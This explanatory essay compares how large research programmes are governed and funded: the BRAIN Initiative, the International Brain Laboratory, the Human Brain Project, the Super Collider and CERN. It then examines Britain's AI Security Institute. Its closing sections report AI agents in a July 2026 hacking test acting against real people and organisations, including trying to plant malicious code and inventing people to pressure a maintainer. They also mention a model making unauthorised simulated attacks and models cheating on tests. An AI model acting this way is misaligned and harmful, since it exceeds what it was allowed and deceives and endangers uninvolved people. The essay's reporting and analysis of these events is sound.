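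NIH divided most of the initiative's money about evenly between small projects and larger teams, so the two can also be compared within one programme. The team grants produced more papers and citations per dollar than the small five-year grants. But when Bader and colleagues adjusted citations for subject and year, the five best small grants did better than the five best team grants. The same money pays for many more small grants, so their top five should look stronger even if the typical grant is no better. Ordinary NIH grants outside the initiative were also among the most productive per dollar. Large teams can evidently be worth their cost, but these figures don't justify moving all the money to them.

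John Ngai, the initiative's director, has singled out a map of the cells in the part of a mouse's brain that controls movement. A network of 250 scientists on three continents made it, according to the International Brain Initiative's *Shaping the Future of Globally Coordinated Neuroscience* (2021). Other teams worked on decoding speech from human brain activity, or studied how a mother's brain responds to infant cries. The larger teams studied animals from fruit flies to octopuses, and no single team was responsible for fitting their findings together.

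This freedom made data harder to share. Each large team had its own data specialists, who solved its problems well, but in a self-evaluation the teams' data scientists found that they needed more shared standards. The initiative also uses several linked archives. *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem* describes benefits of this arrangement, but also difficulties in making the archives work together. With EBRAINS, the Human Brain Project did better at data sharing.

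### One task for every laboratory

Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget, who had coordinated the open letter, founded the IBL in 2016 with Michael Häusser of University College London. Peter Dayan, one of the mediators, joined them. The laboratory started work in 2017 with $10 million from the Simons Foundation and £10 million from the Wellcome Trust, both private charities. Frégnac holds up the IBL as a model for Europe.

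The founders of the International Brain Laboratory (IBL) knew that brain research lacked the genome project's clear end point. *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) explained that each laboratory usually trains animals on its own task, records from one or two brain regions and analyses the data in its own way, which makes results very hard to combine. The IBL's 21 laboratories agreed to study one behaviour in one species so that they could record from different parts of the brain and pool the results.

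In the IBL's task, a mouse sits in front of a screen with its head held still and its front paws on a small Lego wheel. A striped patch appears on the left or right, and the mouse turns the wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct choice earns a drop of water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a short wait. The patch is sometimes faint or invisible, so the mouse has to guess. For 20 to 100 trials at a time, the patch is four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and then the favoured side switches without warning. A mouse that keeps track of the favoured side will guess better, so the task lets researchers study how the brain combines what the mouse sees with what it expects.

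The first few laboratories to try the same task got startlingly different behaviour from their mice, according to the Simons Foundation's *Building a New Model for Neuroscience Research* (2022). A group of members listed about 50 possible causes, such as humidity and the amount of protein in the food, and spent six months making conditions more alike. A technician, Ines Laranjeira, noticed that the laboratories fed their mice different diets and insisted that they all use the same food. The problem went away, but the laboratories had made several other changes at the same time.

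Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, then reported on 140 mice that learned the basic task in seven laboratories. The fastest mouse took three days and the slowest 59, and learning speed differed between laboratories. Once the mice were trained, their behaviour did not differ significantly from one laboratory to another.

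Recording from the brain was harder to standardise. Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, describe a test in which ten laboratories made 121 attempts to insert the same kind of probe, a thin needle with hundreds of recording sites, at the same place. On average, the probes entered the brain about a third of a millimetre from the target, which is a large distance in a mouse's brain.

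After the researchers removed poor recordings, the laboratories agreed on basic measures such as how often neurons fired. But they sometimes disagreed about how many neurons in a region responded to the patch or to the mouse's choice, a kind of result neuroscientists often publish. An IBL member points out in The Transmitter's *Reproducibility is a team sport* that a single laboratory could not have discovered this. Different analyses of the same IBL data can also give different results, according to *Open Data In Neurophysiology*.

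The simulation Markram planned to build from existing data would have combined measurements from many laboratories that had never gone through this process. Some of the apparent differences between brain regions in the simulation could have come from differences between laboratories.

### Decisions by consent

The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) modelled its decision-making partly on that of the ATLAS experiment at CERN. Any member can make a proposal, and others may object only if they think it could harm the collaboration, not merely because they prefer another idea. Working groups deal with particular problems, such as publications or reproducibility, and their heads attend leadership meetings with representatives of the staff and postdoctoral researchers. The IBL's *Policies* include rules on decisions, credit and conflict resolution.

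Early on, theorists wanted a complicated task that would give them richer data, while experimentalists wanted one that mice could learn in a dozen laboratories. After heated arguments they settled on something in between. Jonathan Pillow, a theorist, thinks the compromise is more interesting than the original choice.

The rules did not give everyone equal influence. Häusser told the Simons Foundation that decisions were being made without enough consultation. For example, the group at first left Olivier Winter, a programmer who had come from the oil industry, out of leadership discussions about software. When some cameras did not synchronise properly with the other equipment, the laboratory heads did not make fixing the problem a priority. Winter warned that the fault was corrupting data, and the group fixed it.

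The IBL later gave representatives of its staff and researchers a vote. But Anne Churchland, a founding member, says in the Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science* (2026) that a few loud voices can still drown out the rest.

Credit is another problem, because the IBL lists itself as first author on some of its main papers, and young scientists usually need to be first authors to get a permanent job. The IBL therefore lets them split their time between the shared work and a project of their own. It also publishes a table of who did what, though employers can easily overlook it.

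Most of this evidence comes from the IBL's members and one of its funders. They are quite open about the difficulties, but they have an interest in showing that the model works.

### The map of 2025

In September 2025 the IBL published two papers in *Nature*. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings by 12 laboratories from 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. The paper counts 621,733 neurons, but this includes signals that mix several cells. The main analyses used the 75,708 neurons that the researchers could clearly separate. They inserted 699 probes, and at least two laboratories repeated each placement. In 2017 the IBL's founders had estimated that fewer than 100 insertions could cover the brain.

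Signals related to movement and reward appeared almost everywhere, though some of the reward signals may simply reflect licking. Signals about the striped patch were less widespread. Signals about the mouse's upcoming choice appeared in many areas, including parts of the hindbrain and cerebellum that studies of visual decisions had mostly overlooked. In the companion paper, 20 to 30 per cent of regions carried information about which side the mouse expected the patch to appear on. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that the results rule out the idea that only a few brain systems handle a behaviour like this.

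No single laboratory could easily have made this map. But it does not show which areas the mouse needs for its decision, and most of the recorded activity had no clear connection to the task. The founders set out to develop a unified theory of one behaviour across the whole brain. Eight years later they had a very good dataset and what they call an "initial appraisal" of it. The Human Brain Project's critics had complained that it produced no such theory. Their own project asks a much narrower question and has not produced one yet either.

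The IBL is now becoming a central technical team that helps other laboratories with their own projects, and it has about three times as many software engineers as when it started. This shift takes it in the same direction as EBRAINS, but the laboratories that needed the IBL's tools had already used them for years.

### The Graphene Flagship under the same funder

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with possible uses in electronics and energy. The flagship brought together universities and companies in 23 countries. Its leaders at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden coordinated them only loosely, according to Scientific American, and by 2015 companies across Europe were quickly joining. According to Frégnac, the flagship later delivered most of the applications it had promised.

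The two flagships had the same funder and rules, but comparing them does not separate the effects of graphene's looser network from those of its easier goal. The network and the goal probably reinforced each other. If a graphene team promises a better sensor, a company can test it and decide whether to buy it, so the flagship's leaders do not have to settle every scientific dispute. A loose network of brain modellers would have had no such customer. The easier goal probably helped graphene's results more than the network did, and the network probably did more to prevent conflict.

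### Private money and a narrow goal

The IBL is the hardest of these programmes for a government to copy. Its founders chose their own colleagues and persuaded two charities to fund the work. A ministry that gave millions to a self-selected group without an open call would face much the same complaints as the Commission did. The founders also did not have to promise politicians a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and they could spend years on mouse food and probe placement before producing a striking result.

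Governments can also fund this kind of research. NIH later gave the IBL one of its large team grants after peer review. Charities might reasonably take the first risk on an unusual collaboration, and governments could support it once it has results. The BRAIN Initiative's pilot grants provide similar early funding, but from public money.

The IBL was also much smaller than the Human Brain Project, and its starting grants came to a few per cent of what that project received. Governing by consent is easier among about 20 laboratories that all want the same experiment to work than among 112 institutions building robots, computers and brain atlases. The timing also helped, because the probes that made the map possible only became available around 2017.

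Centralised organisations can also do good large-scale brain research. The Allen Institute in Seattle is centralised and, like the IBL, privately funded. The IBL's own members credit the institute with major contributions to neuroscience and with leading the way in standardising methods and sharing data. This suggests that a narrow, achievable goal may matter more than whether the organisation has a central leader.

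But how a project is governed partly determines its goal. The IBL's experimentalists could refuse a task they thought mice would never learn, whereas the Human Brain Project's scientists joined after Markram had promised his simulation.

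## How do political funding cycles affect long projects?

The International Brain Laboratory could take its time partly because private charities funded it. Projects that depend on governments rarely have such secure funding, because a large instrument can take ten years to build and many legislatures vote on a new budget every year.

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, when it was about one-fifth complete. Other projects survive but receive much less money than expected. The BRAIN Initiative lost more than half of its yearly budget between 2023 and 2025, and the Human Brain Project received about 60 per cent of the billion euros that politicians had talked about. CERN's treaty has given it better protection than any of these projects had, but has also made it harder to move money when something goes wrong.

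### Four ways to commit public money

Most American government science depends on money that Congress approves one fiscal year at a time. A laboratory may have a ten-year plan and contracts with builders, but its managers can be sure of only this year's budget.

In a multi-year settlement, a government fixes funding several years ahead, so managers can hire people and order equipment with more confidence. A later government may still reopen the settlement, and everyone has to bargain again when it ends.

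With phased grants, a funder announces a large total but signs contracts for one stage at a time, so it can review the work before paying for more. The European Commission funded the Human Brain Project this way.

Treaty contributions are the firmest funding commitment. When several countries agree by treaty to share an organisation's costs, as they do at CERN, no single parliament can close it by leaving it out of next year's budget.

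A programme can combine these methods. The BRAIN Initiative received yearly appropriations and a supplement that Congress had scheduled ten years ahead.

### The Super Collider and the yearly vote

The Super Collider's designers planned to smash protons together in a 54-mile underground ring in Texas. Their proposal ran to 712 pages and cost $60 million to produce, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Physicists thought the machine could reveal the origin of matter, while local politicians expected it to bring 15,000 jobs.

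The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider kept rising. The American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993) gives an early figure of a little over $4 billion. The Department of Energy estimated $5.3 billion in 1987 and $8.25 billion in 1991, according to LegiStorm's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), a summary of testimony to Congress. In 1989 a senior official had said the department would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. By 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, expected it to cost somewhat less than $11 billion and promised a firm estimate by the following June.

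The House of Representatives was enthusiastic about the Superconducting Super Collider at first. Mervis's *House Vote On SSC Construction Funds Seen As Major Step* reported a lopsided vote for $110 million to begin construction, when the project was expected to cost $6 billion. In 1991 an attempt to cancel it failed by 165 votes to 251, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*. In 1992 the House voted 232 to 181 to end it. But the Senate supported the collider, and negotiators from the two chambers restored the money, according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*. In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 to end it, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The share of voting members who wanted to stop the project had risen from 40 to 65 per cent in two years.

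Supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider hoped the negotiators would rescue it a second time. They kept its critics out of the talks, and the negotiators restored its full budget. This added to many House members' resentment of the appropriations committees' power. On 19 October 1993, the House voted 282 to 143 to send its negotiators back with instructions to terminate the project, according to AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993).

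By then the collider had cost more than $2 billion, including money from Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider* reported that the bill set aside $640 million to begin shutting it down. That money was originally meant for construction. President Clinton signed the bill but called the termination "a serious loss" for physics, according to the Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993).

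### Why the House turned against the collider

Congress cancelled the collider but kept the space station, which cost far more and had many of the same problems. The simplest explanation is that the collider became too expensive while Congress was trying to reduce the budget deficit, but this is probably incomplete given that the station survived. Opposition to the collider did grow along with its cost estimates, and a spokesman for the laboratory admitted that it had become a symbol of the effort to cut spending.

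AIP suggests that the space station survived and the collider was cancelled because of jobs. The station supported many more jobs, in more parts of the country, while the collider's were concentrated in Texas. The collider had also lost some political support when Clinton replaced George Bush, who claimed Texas as his home state. Accounts differ on how hard Clinton fought for the collider.

Bad management gave the collider's opponents more to criticize. The project had no accounting system that could track its spending accurately. In June 1993 government investigators reported that employees had spent public money on liquor, parties and $56,000 of potted plants, according to Time. These sums were tiny compared with the cost of the tunnel. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the collider, thought they mattered because small scandals were about the only part of the project that members of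 Congress could understand.

Opponents also complained constantly that other countries were paying very little towards the collider, according to AIP, though the Senate was never as interested in foreign money. The end of the Cold War may have mattered too. Physicists had helped build the atomic bomb, and for decades their research had seemed important to national security, but according to the May 1993 testimony, nobody expected direct security benefits from the collider.

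The arrival of newly elected members is a less convincing explanation for the defeat. Many had campaigned on cutting spending, and 81 of the 113 who took part in the key vote opposed the collider. But longer-serving members also opposed it, by 201 to 111 based on the October totals. The 1992 election made the defeat larger, but the collider would probably have lost anyway.

Rising costs made the collider vulnerable, and the concentration of its benefits in one state probably explains why it was cancelled and the space station was not. Because its funding went to a vote every year, opponents who lost in 1991 and in the 1992 negotiations could try again in 1993.

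### How the number of votes changes the odds

Frequent votes can make a long project less likely to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that a project faces a 5 per cent risk of cancellation at each vote, regardless of earlier results. With annual votes, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With a vote every five years, it faces only two votes in that time, and its chance rises to 0.95^2, or about 90 per cent. Each five-yearly vote would need to carry a risk of about 23 per cent to be as dangerous as five annual votes.

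A project with an independent 5 per cent risk of cancellation each year would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. In practice, the risk in one year is tied to the risk in the last, because the deficit, the cost estimates and most of the legislators are usually the same. After 56 per cent of voting House members opposed the Super Collider in 1992, its risk in 1993 was much higher than 5 per cent. LIGO depended on an agency with a yearly budget and still lasted more than 20 years before it detected anything, but it cost a small fraction of what the collider did and its agency was strongly committed to it.

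The result also depends on how risk varies between projects. Suppose half of all projects are completely safe, while the other half face a 10 per cent risk at every vote. The average risk at the first vote is still 5 per cent, but about 67 per cent of projects survive ten yearly votes, compared with 90 per cent when there are only two votes. Less frequent votes still help, though by less than in the simple example, and they help only the projects in political danger, some of which may deserve to be in danger.

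A vote on five years of funding may also be riskier than a vote on one year, because more is at stake and opponents have more reason to organise. The example also ignores cuts, which can do a lot of damage to a project without anyone voting to end it.

### The BRAIN Initiative's scheduled supplement

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which scheduled extra money for several medical research programmes until 2026. The BRAIN Initiative's share was $1.511 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Congress still had to approve the money each year, but it did not count towards general spending limits, and Congress provided the full amount.

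The supplement started at $10 million in 2017 and varied a lot from year to year. The rest of the initiative's budget, called its base, came from ordinary yearly appropriations. The table shows both for recent fiscal years, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| 2021 | 460 | 100 | 560 |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
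| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

Ngai's *Congress passes budget bill, NIH BRAIN Initiative receives $60M additional funds* gives the totals for 2020 and 2021, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives those for 2022 through 2025. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives the 2026 figure.

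Most of the damage dates from 2023, the initiative's best-funded year. The supplement rose by $298 million that year, and Congress cut the base by $238 million. When the supplement fell the next year, as scheduled in law, Congress did not restore the base. The supplement's exemption from spending limits may have encouraged the cut, since legislators could use the supplement for brain research and spend ordinary money on something else.

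In 2025 the Cures Act's funding schedule left the BRAIN Initiative worse off than most of NIH. Congress could not agree on a new budget and mostly kept NIH at the previous year's level, but it reduced the Cures Act money to the scheduled amount. The BRAIN Initiative lost $81 million.

According to NIH, the initiative's planners asked in 2014 for $400 million a year until 2020 and then $500 million a year until 2025. Congress gave it about $2.58 billion from 2021 to 2025, slightly more than the $2.5 billion in the plan, before adjusting for inflation. But the funding was uneven from year to year. A laboratory that hires people in a good year may have to let them go two years later, because it cannot easily save money from 2023 to pay them in 2025.

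The BRAIN Initiative's supplement has now ended. The drop in funding is $195 million, and 150 organisations asked Congress to make up for it by giving the initiative $468 million in 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. If the base stays at $234 million and nothing replaces the supplement, the initiative will have about a third of its 2023 budget.

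Congress has not settled the matter. The House committee's bill would keep NIH's total almost level (COSSA, *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill*, 2026) and has no direct Cures Act funding (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill on 16 November, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began. Stopgap funding expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

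NIH can protect individual projects by paying for several years of a grant upfront, and it has begun to do this more often. But the same budget then supports fewer new projects. With $100 million, an agency can start 100 projects that each cost $1 million a year, but only 20 if it pays for five years upfront. The Transmitter reports that researchers worry about how much the initiative's budget will cover under this policy.

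### The Human Brain Project's missing money

In slides from September 2015, the Human Brain Project expected €500 million from the European Commission and €500 million from partners. The Commission could announce the partners' half, but it could not make national governments pay it.

The slides list planned EU grants of €54 million, €89 million, €88 million and €150 million up to September 2023, then €100 million for another two years. The grants total €481 million, slightly less than the Commission's half of the funding.

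The schedule helps to settle how much of the project's €607 million came from the EU. The Commission's outside assessors described all of it as EU funding, while Scientific American reported that the EU had paid €406 million. The four grants scheduled up to September 2023 add up to €381 million, which is €25 million less than the magazine's figure, and a modest extra grant could explain the difference. If the assessors were right, the Commission must have paid €226 million more than it had planned, to a project where reduced EU funding was already a concern in 2015. The EU's share was therefore almost certainly about €406 million, and the other €201 million came from elsewhere.

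On these figures, the Commission provided about 81 per cent of its half, and the partners about 40 per cent of theirs. The partners accounted for roughly three-quarters of the €393 million shortfall. These figures are less precise than they look, because institutions can differ in what they count as a contribution, for example whether they include the salaries of existing staff.

Research Professional News reported that the mediators had warned of reduced EU money, widening scientific goals and national agencies that were reluctant to become partners. The agencies' reluctance is understandable, since the Commission had chosen the project and hundreds of neuroscientists were threatening to boycott it. Two years after the start, the managers could list only six partnering projects, including one funded by the EU itself. In their slides, they suggested that national governments launch their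 own programmes to support the project.

The Commission's own phased grants were fairly reliable. Its total funding stayed close to the schedule until 2023, despite the crisis and the change of leadership. It did not pay the last €100 million as planned, though EBRAINS later received a smaller grant. Most of the overall shortfall came from money that nobody had firmly committed.

### What CERN's treaty protects

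CERN's member states have a much stronger obligation to pay. A government that wants to save money must either persuade the others to shrink the whole laboratory or leave and give up its vote. Britain and Germany both pressed for savings at different times, but neither could have cancelled the Large Hadron Collider alone.

This arrangement also makes it hard to get more money quickly. When the collider went over budget in 2001, CERN had to cover most of the overrun itself, which left less for its other research. Congress could have covered an overrun of that size with one appropriation, but CERN needed support from many governments, several of which were trying to limit their own spending.

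A treaty also ties money to one organisation and its field. If another science becomes more important, governments can't easily move CERN's budget there, and reducing its permanent staff is expensive. That may be acceptable in particle physics, where researchers expected to need large accelerators for decades. It would be riskier in a field whose methods might change a lot in five years.

### The case for short cycles

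Protecting a project's funding is only good if the project deserves it. In *Super Boondoggle*, Jeffreys (1992) argued for cancelling the Super Collider after five years of rising cost estimates and growing doubts about its scientific merit. In the House debate of June 1993, Representative Jim Slattery said that the question came down to costs and benefits, and that nobody would worry so much about the collider without a $300 billion deficit (AIP, *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding*, 1993).

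Finishing the collider would have cost up to $9 billion more, according to the last estimate. A five-year funding deal at the 1989 price would have delayed the next decision until about 1994, when construction might have been too far along to stop. Yearly votes also discourage managers from hiding bad news for long, but give them a reason to start with a low estimate.

*Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, had discussed the risk of overruns and listed joining CERN to build the Large Hadron Collider among Congress's options. CERN later found the Higgs boson. The SSC might have found it sooner, or found something else, but the decision to stop building it looks more reasonable because another laboratory could do much of the same science.

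Yearly votes can protect research. For 2026 the president asked Congress to cut NIH's budget by about 40 per cent, but Congress increased it by 1 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. A legislature with less control over the yearly budget might have found it harder to refuse the cut.

The weakness of this case is that legislators mostly judge whether a project is affordable and popular. Few opponents of the Super Collider said its science was bad. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the campaign against it, told the House it was good science but not affordable. A member of the committee that handled the energy budget told officials that nobody on the committee could challenge them, "because we don't know a damn thing". Legislators like these can spot missing accounts, but they're less likely to notice that no result could show a brain simulation to be wrong.

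Short funding cycles don't guarantee that anyone will stop a failing project. The European Commission reviewed the Human Brain Project repeatedly and kept paying, even after its reviewers demanded major changes. The Commission had chosen the project, so stopping it would have meant admitting a very public mistake. The US National Science Foundation had a better arrangement with LIGO. It could withhold money until the plans were credible, and it didn't have to ask Congress to reconsider the whole idea each time.

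## Who steers research at public AI safety institutes?

Officials and the researchers they employ decide most of what public AI safety institutes study, while outside scientists mostly advise. Ministers can redirect an institute or move it to another department. AI companies also influence the research, because they usually decide which unreleased models an institute's staff can test.

Mediators who examined the Human Brain Project in 2015 found that some of its directors benefited from money they helped allocate, and that its founder belonged to every board meant to advise him. Similar questions apply to Britain's AI Security Institute, which now gives out grants as well as doing its own research. It has no conflict of interest as blatant as the Human Brain Project's, but it has little independent scientific review and depends heavily on the companies whose products it tests.

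### A unit of the Cabinet Office

The AI Security Institute is part of a ministry and has no separate legal status. It was a directorate of the technology department until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the institute among the bodies that moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

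The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of spreading AI through the civil service, so the people who look for dangers in AI work for a department that promotes its use. The old arrangement had the same conflict, since one senior official was responsible for both AI opportunities and the institute. There is no public sign that anyone has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

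In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for two equal leaders to run a staff of about 200. According to the first advert, *Director AISI*, the director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer on scientific direction. The second advert, *Chief Research Officer*, offered "high stakes decisions about technical focus areas" and a salary of at least £230,000, well above the director's. On paper this is a good design, because it gives one scientist clear responsibility for the research.

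It is unclear whether anyone has taken the research post. In August the institute named Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and former government adviser, as director, and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Burnikell is an official who previously set the institute's research strategy. In November the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) and called them both its directors.

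The institute's scientific leadership was changing at the same time. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, announced that he would leave to start an alignment research organisation. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stepped back in September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### How the staff choose what to study

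The AI Security Institute's research covers cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse, alignment, control of models that may be misaligned, AI systems acting on their own, AI's influence on people's opinions, and society's resilience. The institute's leaders choose these areas, but the research directors below them have a lot of freedom. A 2025 job advert, *Research Director*, invited applicants to lead one of three existing teams or propose a new one, and said the director would set the team's vision.

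In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes how the institute's work changed as its staff learned more. They began with a team for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, but soon split it up because different risks need different research. Companies already had safeguards against people using models to make biological weapons, so the institute could try to break them. No company had defences against a model escaping human control, so researchers had to invent some and then attack them, and alignment was harder still.

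Urgent tests compete with this slower research for staff. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. When a minister needs to know this week what a new model can do, an institute will usually put that work ahead of an alignment question that may take five years to answer.

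The AI Security Institute publishes many papers and gives away its testing software, Inspect. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI helps pay for the institute's grants, so this is good evidence that the money has not stopped the institute from publishing results unfavourable to the company.

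But The New York Times reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a method for getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot would help people who want to do harm. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy is justified in this way.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025 with £15 million. The fund grew to £27 million as other backers joined, including the Canadian and Australian institutes, two British public research funders, several charities and investors, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI.

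*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 projects won grants. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000, and recipients could also get computing credits. The projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

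This variety suits alignment research because, according to Irving, there is no single bet "that is all that likely to work". The institute keeps some influence after making the awards because its own alignment researchers can help shape the projects and advise the teams.

The programme's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). The AI Security Institute later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university can't easily build a permanent research group on a one-off grant, though such a grant can pay for a good project.

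In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the institute's technical staff are its most critical asset and that it should not stretch them by becoming a research funder. They would rather it helped build up the British firms that test AI and worked with the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on a few neglected problems, such as tracing what an AI agent has done.

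### Who benefits from the grants

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, is on the project's advisory board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the project's grants. Bengio also sits on the institute's advisory board, and LawZero lists Irving on its website.

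These connections don't show that anyone acted improperly, although they look bad. Alignment is a small field, and a fund that excluded everyone with connections would lose many of the people best able to judge the applications. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's "direction and research focus", which may not include choosing the grants. The institute could settle the matter by publishing who assessed each application and who recused themselves.

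The Human Brain Project's conflicts of interest were more serious than Bengio's and Kolter's because they involved the people in charge, and Bengio and Kolter do not run the British institute. The institute's managers are a more likely source of bias, since they decide how to divide money between their own teams and outsiders. They may still be right to favour their own staff.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. He gave up a large gain, since the company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. By contrast, Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, which also supports the Alignment Project, planned to keep his post while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the AI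 minister that this was "a clear conflict of interest" (the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### Outside review and challenge

The institute's advisory board brings together specialists in machine learning and national security. It can give managers useful advice but does not appear to have the power to reject their plans. Journals peer-review some of the institute's papers, including a large study in *Science* of how chatbots change people's political opinions. Peer review can find mistakes in a finished study, but it comes too late to affect the institute's choice of what to study.

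Outsiders can complain about the institute's direction. When it took its present name in February 2025 and began working with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the AI Now Institute objected to the turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). Members of Parliament can question ministers about the UK institute, and ministers are expected to answer. But Parliament mostly discusses the institute's powers and its place in government, and few members could judge whether it has chosen the right alignment experiments.

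Scientists also have less leverage than the Human Brain Project's critics had, because the British institute could continue most of its work without university researchers. It does need the AI companies' cooperation to keep testing unreleased models.

### What the companies control

The institute cannot legally require a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but the episode showed that the institute could lose access because of a US government decision, even if the companies were willing to cooperate.

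Even with access, institute staff don't see everything. The AI Security Institute says it has privileged access to companies' development methods, while the New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies share a little more with the institute than with everyone else. This limit matters most for alignment research. To learn why a model cheats on a software test, a researcher would want to change its training and see what happens, and often only the company can do that.

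Irving used to think that most important safety research belonged inside the companies for this reason, but he now calls that "a bad take". He accepts that some experiments need a company's full access and scale, but thinks company safety teams tend to explore a narrow range of ideas, partly because of groupthink. He knows these teams well from working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but he was also about to start an independent research organisation when he wrote this.

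Companies also compete with the institute for people. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work there. Some call their time there a "tour of duty". Researchers who expect to return to industry may be reluctant to offend a future employer, although there is little sign of this in the institute's published results.

The institute depends less on companies for computing because it has priority access to public supercomputers. Its grant-holders rely more on donated credits. Other government research is also moving towards donated credits. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

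### The test that went wrong in July 2026

In July 2026 the institute had to investigate a failure of its own. Its staff were running a cybersecurity test in which AI agents, models that work through many steps by themselves, tried to break into simulated networks. The staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the companies' filters against misuse to find out the most a capable attacker could get out of the models.

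The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models. In ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

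The agents began doing this on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems three days later, on the 28th, and stopped the tests within an hour.

The institute disclosed the incident within about nine days. It named the models, told the affected software platform and admitted several mistakes. Errors in some tasks led the agent to conclude that it had no legitimate way to succeed. Nobody was monitoring the agents live. The managers had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and had not reconsidered it soon enough.

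The AI Security Institute disclosed its mistakes more quickly and fully than the European Commission did during the Human Brain Project's troubles. In October it described the security changes it had made to its tests after the failure, and published a study of why the model had behaved as it did.

But the institute was investigating itself, and at times it was too lenient with itself. It called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although its staff had not been looking for it and general security monitoring caught it. The institute planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but the two were still working out the scope when the institute published its report. METR has the right expertise, but CERN handled this better in 2001, when its Council set up an outside review of the managers and received the findings itself.

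The people at risk were strangers who had not agreed to take part. A university team would normally need an ethics committee's approval for an experiment that might involve the public. The institute's tests were not meant to involve anyone, but this one did, so a similar outside check on its riskiest tests seems worthwhile.

### The United States, the European Union and Canada

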